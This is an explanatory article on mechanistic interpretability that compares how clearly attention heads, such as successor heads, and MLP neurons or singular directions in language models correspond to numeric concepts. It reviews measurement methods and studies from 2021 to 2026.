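# Do MLP neurons and directions in language models correspond to numeric concepts, as some attention heads seem to?

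## What it means for part of a network to correspond to a number

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers) process each position on its own. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained model's behaviour by examining these parts.

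Numbers are well suited to studying what parts of a network correspond to because their properties are exact, so nobody disputes that 37 is odd. Researchers have found attention heads, the components of attention layers, whose numeric function can be described in a phrase. Successor heads, for example, turn a number into the next one. Researchers disagree about whether MLP layers contain neurons or directions that correspond to numeric concepts as clearly, and some of the disagreement is about what would count as such a correspondence.

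### The parts of a transformer

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) uses three Llama-3 models because their tokenizers give each integer from 0 to 999 its own token, so "37" occupies one position. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, "37" takes up two positions, and a neuron that seems to track last digits may simply respond to the token "7".

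Each position then carries a running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back in. After the last layer, the output embedding, a matrix with one vector per token, turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities.

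An attention head does two separable things. It computes a weight $a_j$ for each position $j$ up to the current one, which fixes how much it attends there. It also multiplies the residual stream $x_j$ at that position by a fixed matrix, its OV matrix, and writes the result into the current position:

$$\text{head output} = \sum_j a_j \, W_{OV} \, x_j$$

Once the weights are fixed, the output is a linear function of the vectors the head attends to.

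An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it as a sum over its hidden units, the neurons. Without constant bias terms the formula is

$$y = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector that the layer reads, $k_i$ is the input vector of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is its output vector. The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ points along $k_i$. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear; a common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The resulting single number is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when it is positive. The input decides how much of $v_i$ the neuron adds, and never which way $v_i$ points. (Many recent models use a gated MLP layer, in which a second input vector rescales the activation, but each neuron still has one fixed output vector.)

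A neuron can therefore correspond to a number on its input side, through what makes it fire, or on its output side, through the tokens that $v_i$ promotes. These numbers may differ, since a neuron could fire on 37 and promote 38.

### One token, several numeric concepts

The token "37" has many properties that part of a network might track:

- its identity: exactly 37
- its last digit: 7, as in 17 and 97
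- its magnitude: near 37, which is a matter of degree, so that 40 is closer to it than 90
- its range: 30 to 39, with sharp edges, so that 39 belongs in full and 40 not at all
- its parity: odd
- its place in an order: 38 comes next
- being a number at all, as opposed to a word or a comma

A neuron that fires on "37" in one sentence is consistent with every item on this list, but testing it on other numbers can separate most of them. For example, 47 has the same last digit but is outside the range, while 38 is in the range and has nearly the same magnitude but a different last digit and parity. Among whole numbers, only 37 is followed by 38, so inputs cannot distinguish that property from identity. The evidence has to come from whether the neuron promotes 38 in the output.

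### Selectivity, coverage and causal effect

A unit is a neuron, a direction or anything else with a single activation value. It corresponds cleanly to a concept if it passes three tests.

- Selectivity: of the inputs on which the unit fires, what share have the concept?
- Coverage: of the inputs that have the concept, on what share does the unit fire?
- Causal effect: does changing the unit change the model's output as the concept predicts?

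Suppose that, among the numbers from 0 to 99, a neuron fires only on the ten that end in 7. Its scores depend on the concept a researcher proposes for it.

| Proposed concept | Numbers that have it | Selectivity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 37 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/1 |
| Range 30 to 39 | 10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Last digit 7 | 10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Odd | 50 | 10/10 | 10/50 |
| Any number | 100 | 10/10 | 10/100 |

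A neuron that fires exactly on numbers ending in 7 also has perfect selectivity for "odd" and "any number", and perfect coverage of "exactly 37", so neither measure alone is enough to identify its concept. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) make the same point in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a neuron for pets, which has perfect selectivity for "animal" and perfect coverage of "dog". They also tested 18 scoring methods from the literature and found that many give nearly the same score when half of a concept's labels are removed.

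Real neurons are less tidy. A hypothetical neuron, tested on the same hundred numbers and 900 ordinary words, might fire on 40 tokens: all ten numbers that end in 7, and 30 unrelated words. Its coverage is 10/10 and its selectivity is 10/40, so it passes the coverage test but fails the selectivity test. If only strong activations count, and the remaining tokens are 17, 37, 47 and 87, selectivity rises to 4/4 and coverage drops to 4/10, although the neuron hasn't changed. If the model still correctly answers 99 of 100 prompts asking for the last digit of a number ending in 7 when the neuron is set to zero, the neuron fails the causal test at either cut-off.

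*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of the cut-off. It applied close versions of these tests to features, which are directions that a separate network (a sparse autoencoder) learns from a model's activations. Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens on which one feature was barely active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The overall figure was 81%, compared with 0.13% of all training tokens. Tests for numbers also need this comparison with the base rate, because on a test set of only numbers, every neuron is perfectly selective for "being a number".

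Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-4 had written a description of each neuron, and these 300 came from the small group whose descriptions had the best scores. Average coverage (which the paper calls "precision") was 0.64, and average selectivity (which it calls "recall") was 0.50. One neuron, described as "years, specifically four-digit years", fired on a sentence about 1959 but also on one about revamping a website, and did not fire on 2003. To test whether such a neuron has a causal effect, the experimenter gives the model the prompt "The year after Y is", replaces the neuron's value with its value for a different year, and checks whether the answer changes to match. Huang and colleagues found little or no causal effect across their tests. This is evidence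 against the descriptions at least as much as against the neurons, because the original scores were based on ten text excerpts per neuron, five of them chosen because the neuron fired most strongly there.

### Why one neuron may respond to several things

Neurons often lack selectivity because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

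The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over several neurons. Only as many directions as there are dimensions can all be perpendicular to one another, so some feature directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of others. The errors stay tolerable as long as few features are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) points out that large models have information about people who are not very prominent, presumably more of them than the models have neurons. If numbers are stored this way, "last digit 7" could have a clean direction in a layer where no single neuron is clean.

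Polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence for superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two features, each on its own neuron. If this arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Training can also favour polysemantic neurons without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each with its own correct next token. The prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron fires on one input and about 0.7 if it fires on two.

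Polysemanticity is also hard to measure. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that much apparent polysemanticity comes from shared word forms, as when a neuron fires on both senses of "bank". A neuron that fires on "37" as a price, an age and a bus route could look polysemantic for the same reason, even if it reliably tracks one numeral. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

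### How researchers measure a correspondence

Vocabulary projection multiplies a neuron's output vector by the output embedding and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This would reveal a neuron that promotes 7, 17 and 27 without running any text through the model. How well the method works depends on the layer. Geva and colleagues compared each neuron's top token with the token that actually followed the text on which the neuron fired most strongly. In the first ten layers of a 16-layer model, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, agreement rose to 3.5%, still low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. They suggest that early layers may not write in the same space as the output embedding, in which case finding no number tokens there would be little evidence about whether a neuron is numeric.

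A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property such as parity from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so Shi and colleagues place probes near the bottom of a six-level scale of claims about features, with interventions near the top. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present. In one of their examples, two features share one dimension with opposite signs. No linear probe can recover more than half the variance of either feature, but a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it when the features are rare.

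Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. They also warn that other components sometimes compensate for the missing one. In work they cite, this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation can make an important component look minor.

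Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, a researcher can save a component's activation while the model runs on "The number after 37 is", then insert it while the model runs on "The number after 52 is". If the answer moves from 53 towards 38, the component was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Patching an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the correct one tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

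The choice of prompts also determines which concept is being tested. The numbers 37 and 52 differ in last digit, parity, range and magnitude, whereas 37 and 47 share their last digit and parity. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the method of corruption and the measure of change can also alter the result.

### Units of unequal size

Comparing a single neuron with a single attention head is uneven because the head can write a wider range of outputs. A head writes into a subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions according to Elhage and colleagues, and it can write a different vector there for each vector it attends to. One head can therefore, in principle, turn 37 into 38 and 52 into 53. A neuron can only add more or less of the same vector. It can mark a last digit, promote "38" or grow with a number's magnitude, but mapping many numbers to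 their successors takes a group of neurons.

A whole MLP layer is much larger than an attention head, typically with four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The model that Geva and colleagues examined had 4,096 neurons per layer and 65,536 in all, and between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input. In at least about 68% of cases, the token that the layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons. A layer could therefore perform a numeric function that isn't visible in any of its neurons.

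Comparing 65,536 neurons with a few hundred numeric concepts on a small test set is likely to produce some good matches by chance. Directions are even easier to fit, because a linear probe in a 1,024-dimensional space can reproduce any labelling of a hundred numbers, including a random one, if their vectors are linearly independent. A direction for "last digit 7" is therefore weak evidence that the network represents that concept unless it also works on numbers that the probe never saw in training.

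Selectivity and coverage do not apply directly to heads, because a head has no single activation value. Oikarinen and colleagues leave heads out of their framework for that reason. Researchers have to judge a head in other ways, such as by checking what its OV matrix does to each number. Research on heads also started earlier. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked mainly on models without MLP layers, partly because they had had much less success understanding those layers.

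## What the weights alone show about heads and MLP layers

Heads and neurons need different tests when a model is processing text, but singular value decomposition works on the weights of both. A head's OV matrix and an MLP layer's two weight matrices all read from or write to the residual stream, and the method splits each matrix into the directions along which it acts. In 2022, researchers used it to compare heads with MLP layers in GPT-2 models. Their impression was that each head tends to involve one broad theme, while each MLP layer mixes many. This is an early version of the claim that heads are cleaner than MLP layers, but the work covers all kinds of words and discusses numbers only briefly.

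### Splitting a weight matrix into directions

Singular value decomposition writes a matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k \, w_k \, r_k^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

When the matrix acts on a vector $x$, piece $k$ takes the dot product $r_k \cdot x$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and adds that amount of $w_k$ to the output. We can therefore call $r_k$ a read direction and $w_k$ a write direction. These singular vectors all have length 1, the read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. If $r_1$ in some head were a direction for month names and $w_1$ a direction for numbers, attending to "March" would raise the scores of number tokens.

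In GPT-2 medium the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, but a head's OV matrix has rank 64, so only 64 of its singular values are above zero. An MLP layer has an input matrix, made of its neurons' input vectors, and an output matrix, made of their output vectors. Each has up to 1,024 pieces. The input matrix's read directions and the output matrix's write directions lie in the residual stream, and the other half of each piece is a pattern over the layer's 4,096 neurons. Because the nonlinear function acts between the two matrices, a piece of the input matrix has no particular partner in the output matrix.

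Vocabulary projection works on any singular vector that lies in the residual stream, just as it does on a neuron's output vector. Flipping the signs of both paired singular vectors, $w_k$ and $r_k$, leaves the matrix unchanged, so each vector yields two lists of tokens, one for each sign. For an input matrix, the lists suggest what the layer reads. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the end, so the projection also compares the singular vector with the token embeddings that enter the model.

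### One theme per head, many per MLP layer

The 2022 study projected singular vectors in this way without running any text through the models. In layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, one head's vectors gave lists of words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media, which all belong to one broad subject. Another head's lists were about places, and another's were about organisations. Some heads didn't fit this pattern. One gave clear but unrelated lists for cold, water and animals, and another gave punctuation and lists that the researchers couldn't interpret. Within a single MLP layer, one vector gave words about politics and another gave words about online business. Each list was coherent, but the layer had no common theme. Random matrices gave no coherent lists.

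Most vectors in the early layers were uninterpretable, but a few corresponded to adverbs ending in -ly, pronouns, punctuation, proper names or numbers. The match with numbers covers only the broadest numeric concept, being a number at all.

The researchers judged about 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in later layers to be highly interpretable. They also labelled 960 directions of the MLP input matrices in GPT-2 medium by hand, 40 for each of its 24 layers. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one meaning. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth. The researchers were judging their own method, labelled about three directions a minute, and call their threshold subjective.

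They then automated the labelling by prompting GPT-3 to propose a shared meaning for a direction's top tokens, and used a second prompt to check whether the meaning fitted. They tested the first 30 directions of every MLP layer in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The share that passed both steps rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. The researchers warn that this procedure is biased towards finding meaning. It also failed to reproduce a pattern in the hand labels, in which directions in the middle of the ranking were easier to interpret than those at either end.

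Neither exercise scored heads, so there are no percentages for heads to compare with those for MLP layers. Labelling 50 directions for every head in GPT-2 medium would have meant 19,200 judgements, and the automatic run covered only MLP layers. The researchers describe the contrast between heads and MLP layers as a qualitative feeling that they had not tested quantitatively.

The concept search covered both heads and MLP layers. It turned a set of words into a vector and ranked singular vectors by their cosine similarity to that vector (how closely the two point the same way). A query made of number words would have searched directly for numeric directions, but the worked example used words about fire, which led to a fire direction in a head of layer 22. The matching was also loose. Even a query built from a vector's own top tokens reached a similarity of only about 0.5 with that vector.

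### A whole layer against a small slice

GPT-2 medium has 16 heads in each layer, so the comparison sets units of very different size side by side.

| Unit | Number in the model | Directions in each unit | Directions per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV matrix of a head | 384 | 64 | 16 × 64 = 1,024 |
| MLP input matrix | 24 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| MLP output matrix | 24 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Together, the 16 heads of layer 22 cover writing, places, organisations, cold weather and more, so they look much like an MLP layer that covers politics and online business. A fairer test would compare all the heads of a layer with its MLP layer, or one head with 64 MLP directions. The second comparison is hard because an MLP layer has no built-in groups of neurons comparable to attention heads. If a researcher picked 64 directions with a shared theme, the choice itself would create the unity the test was meant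 to look for.

Nothing forces the 64 directions of a head to be related, so if a count confirms the impression that training groups them by theme, that seems to be a real finding about how heads are organised. But an MLP layer that also handles politics could still have a clean direction for numbers, and for numeric concepts the quality of single directions matters more than the variety within a layer.

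### Directions that the decomposition mixes

Singular vectors are not always unique. Suppose a matrix writes along a "numbers" direction $n$ and a "dates" direction $d$, which are perpendicular, and reads along two other perpendicular directions, $a$ and $b$. If both pieces have strength 3, the matrix is

$$W = 3\,n a^\top + 3\,d b^\top$$

Now rotate each pair of directions by 45 degrees:

$$p = \tfrac{n+d}{\sqrt2}, \quad q = \tfrac{n-d}{\sqrt2}, \quad r = \tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \quad s = \tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

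Multiplying out $3\,p r^\top + 3\,q s^\top$ gives the same $W$, so a computer could return either version. $W$ fixes only the plane that contains $n$ and $d$. In the rotated version, the top tokens of $p$ include both numbers and dates, and $q$ has numbers at one end and dates at the other. A researcher would call $p$ polysemantic, although the matrix contains a numbers direction.

Strengths are rarely exactly equal, but nearly equal strengths cause a similar problem. If the strengths are 3.0 and 2.9, a disturbance of 0.05 that links the two pieces symmetrically turns the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees. With strengths of 3 and 1, the same disturbance turns the vectors by less than 1.5 degrees.

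Such mixing can affect the comparison between heads and MLP layers. If a head's directions all concern writing, mixing two of them still gives a list about writing, whereas mixing two directions of an MLP layer is more likely to give a list about two unrelated things. The large share of coherent MLP directions in the 2022 study suggests that mixing was not severe among the strongest directions, but it could have hidden some weaker numeric ones.

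Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when singular vectors match a model's features. They studied a head's QK matrix, which scores pairs of tokens to decide how much one attends to the other. Their toy model represented 20 features in ten dimensions, and they trained its head to attend when one particular feature was present in the current token and another in an earlier one. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features. The two features also became perpendicular to all the others, whereas without the head the 20 features formed ten pairs pointing in opposite directions. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head responded to 20 pairs of features, and the features in all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors. Each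 pair had a different strength, so the problem of equal singular values did not arise.

These results give some reason to trust the singular vectors of heads, and Franco and colleagues also found signs of the alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models. The results do not carry over to MLP layers, which have a nonlinear function between their two matrices and, if superposition is common, may handle more features than they have perpendicular directions. Suppose an MLP layer had ten overlapping directions, one for each last digit. Singular value decomposition returns only perpendicular vectors, so it could not recover all ten, even if the layer used them reliably.

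### What a list of tokens leaves out

A coherent list of tokens is limited evidence even when the singular vector is stable. If number tokens have similar embeddings, a direction only slightly aligned with them can still have a list full of numbers. The top 15 tokens also show selectivity only at a very strict cut-off, and they give almost no information about how many of the hundreds of number tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the direction covers. A direction for magnitude and a direction for "any number" could produce similar lists. Telling them apart would require comparing the scores of all the number tokens.

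A list of the strongest connections can be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer in which researchers multiplied the weights along the direct path from each input token to each output token. The strongest connection from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affected the output, it made the prediction worse. The researchers attribute such weights to compression, in which many connections share a residual stream of only 256 dimensions and some are side effects of others. Among all the connections from "IN", size was only weakly related to usefulness. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the strongest connections were sensible and helpful.

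Input weights can also be misleading. One feature in the same model fires on line breaks, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. A second route, through the attention layer, roughly cancels the effect of position, so anyone who read only the direct weights would mistake the feature for one that tracks position.

In deeper models, vocabulary projection also skips every later layer. An early MLP layer could write a vector that represents "ends in 7" without promoting any number token, and a later layer could use that vector to choose the answer.

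Heads are easier to study from weights alone than MLP layers, regardless of how clean they are, because a head is linear once its attention pattern is fixed. Its weights therefore give a score for every pair of input and output tokens. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used these scores to test the heads of six models for 20 relations, such as country to capital. A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs in which the correct output token ranks near the top for its input token. One relation pairs a year with the following year, much as successor heads do with numbers. When Elhelo and Geva disabled the heads that scored highest on this relation, accuracy on that task fell from 0.92 to 0.00. When they disabled random heads instead, it fell only to 0.87.

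An MLP layer has no fixed table of this kind, because the effect of one token's vector depends on what else the residual stream contains at that position. Researchers have been able to name numeric functions for heads partly because heads' weights are easier to read. This doesn't make the functions less real, since silencing the heads removed the behaviour. The lack of a similar catalogue for MLP layers is only weak evidence that they have no such functions.

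### The search for numeric directions since 2022

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested which singular directions GPT-2 small uses. They decomposed the matrices of every head and MLP layer and gave each direction an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. They then trained these weights, pushing as many as possible towards 0 while keeping the model's output probabilities close to the original. In the OV and MLP matrices, a direction with weight 0 took its value from a corrupted prompt instead.

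In one of Ahmad and colleagues' tasks, which tests comparison of years, the model reads "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" and has to continue with a number above 14. They could remove 95% of the directions with only a modest change in the output probabilities. But the pruned model's exact match with the full model was 0.33, compared with 0.77 and 0.86 on two tasks about names and pronouns. The low score is hard to interpret because many continuations are correct, and they report no accuracy for the year task. If the pruned model answers 40 where the full model answers 28, it is still right. The result supports the claim that the remaining 5% of directions roughly preserve the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how well they preserve the comparison itself.

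The directions that the researchers name for this task belong to the QK matrices of three heads. One direction in head 1 of layer 9 and one in head 9 of layer 6 gave their highest scores to the last two digits of the year in every prompt. Such a direction lets the head locate the number. To show that it also tracks the number's value, the researchers would have had to compare its scores for, say, 14 and 72. Another direction in the layer 6 head picked out the same token in 83% of prompts but received a weight close to 0, so a direction can locate the number reliably even when the task doesn't depend on that direction.

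They name no numeric direction in an MLP layer, although the procedure covered the MLP matrices. A table in their appendix lists "number-related" directions, but these are in attention heads and relate to grammatical number, promoting words such as "they" and "their".

The pronoun task used by Ahmad and colleagues shows why a clear vocabulary projection needs a causal test. The strongest direction in head 7 of layer 11 promotes "herself", "her" and "hers". Its average activation was 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women, so it could not help choose the pronoun, and its weight fell almost to 0. A direction in layer 10 that promotes similar words averaged −0.273 on prompts about men and 0.652 on prompts about women, and it kept its full weight. When they replaced the values of all the gender directions with those typical of the opposite gender, 83.5% of "he" predictions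 became "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions became "he". Doubling the strength of the directions raised these figures to 100% and 67%.

Researchers could run the same test on a candidate numeric direction in an MLP layer by swapping its values between prompts about 1314 and 1372.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) deals with MLP layers directly, again in the GPT-2 family. It treats each piece of a decomposed MLP matrix as a "detector-effector unit": the read vector detects a pattern in the input and determines how much of the write vector the unit adds. The method then estimates how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction on actual inputs, which goes beyond listing tokens. It needs no separately trained network, such as a sparse autoencoder, and the abstract reports that it finds dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that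 need one. The abstract mentions no directions for numbers. If any turned up in an output matrix, a researcher would still have to run numbers through the model to learn which ones trigger them, because the read vectors there detect patterns of neuron activations.

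## Attention heads that act on numbers

Successor heads are the best-documented attention heads with a numeric function. *Successor Heads* (Gould et al., 2023) describes them as heads that increment tokens with a natural order, such as "3" to "4" or "Monday" to "Tuesday". The researchers found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The same head handles numbers, days and months, so the numeric concept involved is position in an order, which is not unique to numbers.

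### How the test for a successor head works

Gould and colleagues identified these heads mainly from their weights. Their test follows a single token through four steps:

1. The embedding matrix $W_E$ supplies the vector for "Monday".
2. The first MLP layer, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$, transforms that vector.
3. The head's OV matrix, $W_{OV}$, turns the result into what the head would write if it attended only to "Monday".
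4. The output embedding, $W_U$, turns that into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

For all tokens together, the path is

$$W_U \, W_{OV} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The result is a table with a score for every pair of input and output tokens. The second step matters because a token's vector changes sharply in the first MLP layer. Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, also noticed this change when they repeated the test on another model.

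The scores below are invented to show how the counting works.

| Output token | Input "Monday" | Input "Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Tuesday | **6.2** | 0.2 |
| Wednesday | 3.9 | −0.4 |
| Thursday | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Friday | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Saturday | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Sunday | 0.4 | **5.0** |

For "Monday", the correct successor, "Tuesday", has the highest score, so the head passes. For "Friday", "Sunday" scores slightly higher than "Saturday", so the head fails, even though it gives higher scores to days that come later. The successor score is the share of input tokens for which the head passes. If this head passed for every day except Friday, its successor score on days would be 6/7, or about 0.86.

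The full test uses eight sequences: numerals, number words, ordinal words such as "first" and "second", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. A head counts as a successor head if it scores above one half, so it could fail entirely on some sequences and still qualify.

This score resembles coverage because it measures how many ordered tokens the head increments. It doesn't measure what else the head does. It is also calculated as if the head attends to the right token, which only a test on running text can check.

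The head performs an operation, moving from each item to the next, and the numeric concepts are in the vectors it reads and writes. Gould and colleagues traced the increment to last-digit features, which the head reads from the output of the first MLP layer.

### Succession, acronyms and larger numbers

The clearest example is head 0 of layer 12 (L12H0) in Pythia-1.4B, which scores eight times as high as the next head. Gould and colleagues also tested it on 64 prompts containing numbered lists, where the model has to produce the next number, and it was the most important head on all of them.

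Numbered lists are the setting in which a successor head should matter most. In natural text, the same head has several uses. Gould and colleagues sorted the cases in which L12H0 was the most important head by what it was doing there:

| Behaviour of L12H0 | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Succession | 43.4% |
| Completing acronyms | 23.8% |
| Favouring larger numbers | 18.9% |
| Other | 14% |

Gould and colleagues call this head polysemantic, a term researchers use for neurons that are active for such a mixture of reasons. Succession makes up much less than 43.4% of ordinary text, so the head is strongly specialised. But it is far from perfectly selective, even though the count includes only cases where the head mattered most.

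The preference for larger numbers may be partly a by-product of succession. If a head promotes 38 most when it attends to 37, and 39 and 40 a little less, it will favour larger numbers in any sentence where it attends to 37. This is useful in a phrase like "from 1937 to 19", where many later years are possible. Succession and the preference for larger numbers together make up 62.3% of the cases. Acronyms are harder to connect with the other behaviours, because completing one requires picking out the initials of earlier words.

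Other heads also combine several functions. Elhelo and Geva found that a single head tends to implement more relations in smaller models. Small models have few heads, so some sharing is expected. Other research from 2024 found that related facts are often concentrated in the same heads. In the Llama-3.1 models, groups of heads share some of their weights, and Elhelo and Geva found that heads in one group often implement the same or similar relations. A researcher who counts these heads separately may therefore count one function several times.

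Elhelo and Geva also found heads that map a word for a period of time to a word for a longer one, such as "day" to "month" or "month" to "year". These periods are ordered by length, but the step from one to another is a change of unit. Someone who tested such a head only on words for time could mistake it for a successor head.

### Later tests of successor heads

Ameisen and Batson at Anthropic repeated the test in 2024 on an 18-layer model and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. They included Roman numerals as well as ordinary numerals, number words, letters, days and months. For each token, they checked whether a head gave the correct successor the highest score among tokens from all these sequences. The best head did so for about 80% of tokens and the second-best for about 60%. The second-best head's errors mostly stayed within related groups, such as days, weeks and months.

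The best head also promoted tokens other than the successor. After "1", it promoted "2" but also "two", "second", "February", "3" and "4". It almost always suppressed earlier items in the same list. This pattern would produce a preference for larger numbers.

To separate these effects, Ameisen and Batson applied independent component analysis, which splits data into a few recurring patterns, to the score tables of all the heads. One pattern was close to pure succession. It moved one step along an order but only partly preserved which list the item came from, so "1" led to "2", "two" and "second". Another kind of pattern preserved the list but not the position in it, promoting English numbers of all sorts after any English number. Each head behaved like a weighted mixture of such patterns. On this account, a model treats an item's position in an order, such as "second", and its type, such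 as "numeral", as separate properties, and successor heads change the position while mostly preserving the type.

Ameisen and Batson then checked whether the model relied on these heads. They ran it on full sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and replaced each head's output with its average. The three successor heads, which had the highest weight-based scores and were in layers 10, 11 and 13, ranked first, third and fifth by how much this harmed the model's performance. The heads ranked second and fourth were in layers 3 and 5 and had low scores on the succession pattern. These early heads may produce input for the later ones or act through MLP layers, and a test of the direct path from one head to the output cannot detect either role.

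L12H0's mixed behaviour could also mean that a head is too large a unit of analysis. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a replacement for each attention layer that has hundreds of times more units than the layer has heads, with only a few active on any token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads of a layer, and 64 of them were active at a time. One unit in layer 6 attends to the previous number and predicts the next, while a different unit in layer 5 completes acronyms. These results fit the idea that L12H0 combines two separable functions, but they come from a different model, and nobody has split L12H0 itself in this way.

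Like a neuron, each of these smaller units writes along a single direction, so it can't map every number to its own successor. Another unit in the same model promotes "Four" and "Five", and a complete successor function would presumably need many such units. Breaking heads into these units therefore seems to replace one component that performs an operation with many that promote particular numbers.

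### A test across three newer models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for successor heads in a different way. Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the blocks in an MLP layer. The task used 118 five-item sequences of days, months, ordinal words and numbers from 1 to 99. Each model gave the correct next item in 76% to 81% of cases.

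A successor head should attend to the most recent item, so Xu selected the five heads in each model that attended most selectively from the last position to itself. Xu then replaced their outputs with averages, and did the same for ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Model | Accuracy before | Change without the five selected heads | Average change without five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
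| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38.1 points | −21.0 points |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −80.5 points | −57.5 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | −1.7 points | −21.3 points |

The drop in OLMo is not decisive, because removing random heads is also destructive. All five selected heads are in layer 0, the first layer, where heads do basic processing of the input, so removing almost any five heads from that layer does serious damage. In Pythia, removing random sets of heads changed accuracy by anywhere from −73 points to +1, so the difference from the selected heads is hard to interpret. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads had less effect than removing random ones, and removing heads that mainly attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 57.6 points.

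These results are weak evidence against successor heads, because Xu did not test whether the selected heads increment anything. The best-scoring head in Pythia 1B gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one. Heads in layer 0 also can't be successor heads as Gould and colleagues defined them, because those heads read the output of the first MLP layer, and heads in layer 0 read token vectors before that layer has changed them. The study does show that an attention pattern is not enough to identify a numeric function. A proper replication would compute the successor score in all three models and remove the heads that pass.

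These later tests all used models from 2024 or earlier. It is still an open question whether the largest models of 2026 contain successor heads and, if so, whether those heads are cleaner than L12H0.

### Heads that specialise in an arithmetic operation

Successor heads add one, and researchers have also looked for heads that do more general arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues had already found that only a few heads matter much for addition when Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, studied Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. They disabled each of its 1,024 heads in turn and measured accuracy on 1,600 problems with two-digit numbers. Disabling any one of 976 heads lowered average accuracy by at most 2%. Only three heads lowered it by 10% or more when disabled, and these three affected different operations.

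| Disabled head | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 94.4% | 56.6% | 51.4% |
| Head 22, layer 17 | 42.9% | 72.3% | 50.5% | 48.2% |
| Head 9, layer 15 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 50.9% | 29.5% |
| Head 19, layer 14 | 92.5% | 93.2% | 51.3% | 13.8% |

Head 19 of layer 14 could reasonably be called a division head, and head 22 of layer 17 an addition head that also contributes to subtraction. No head had a comparable effect on multiplication.

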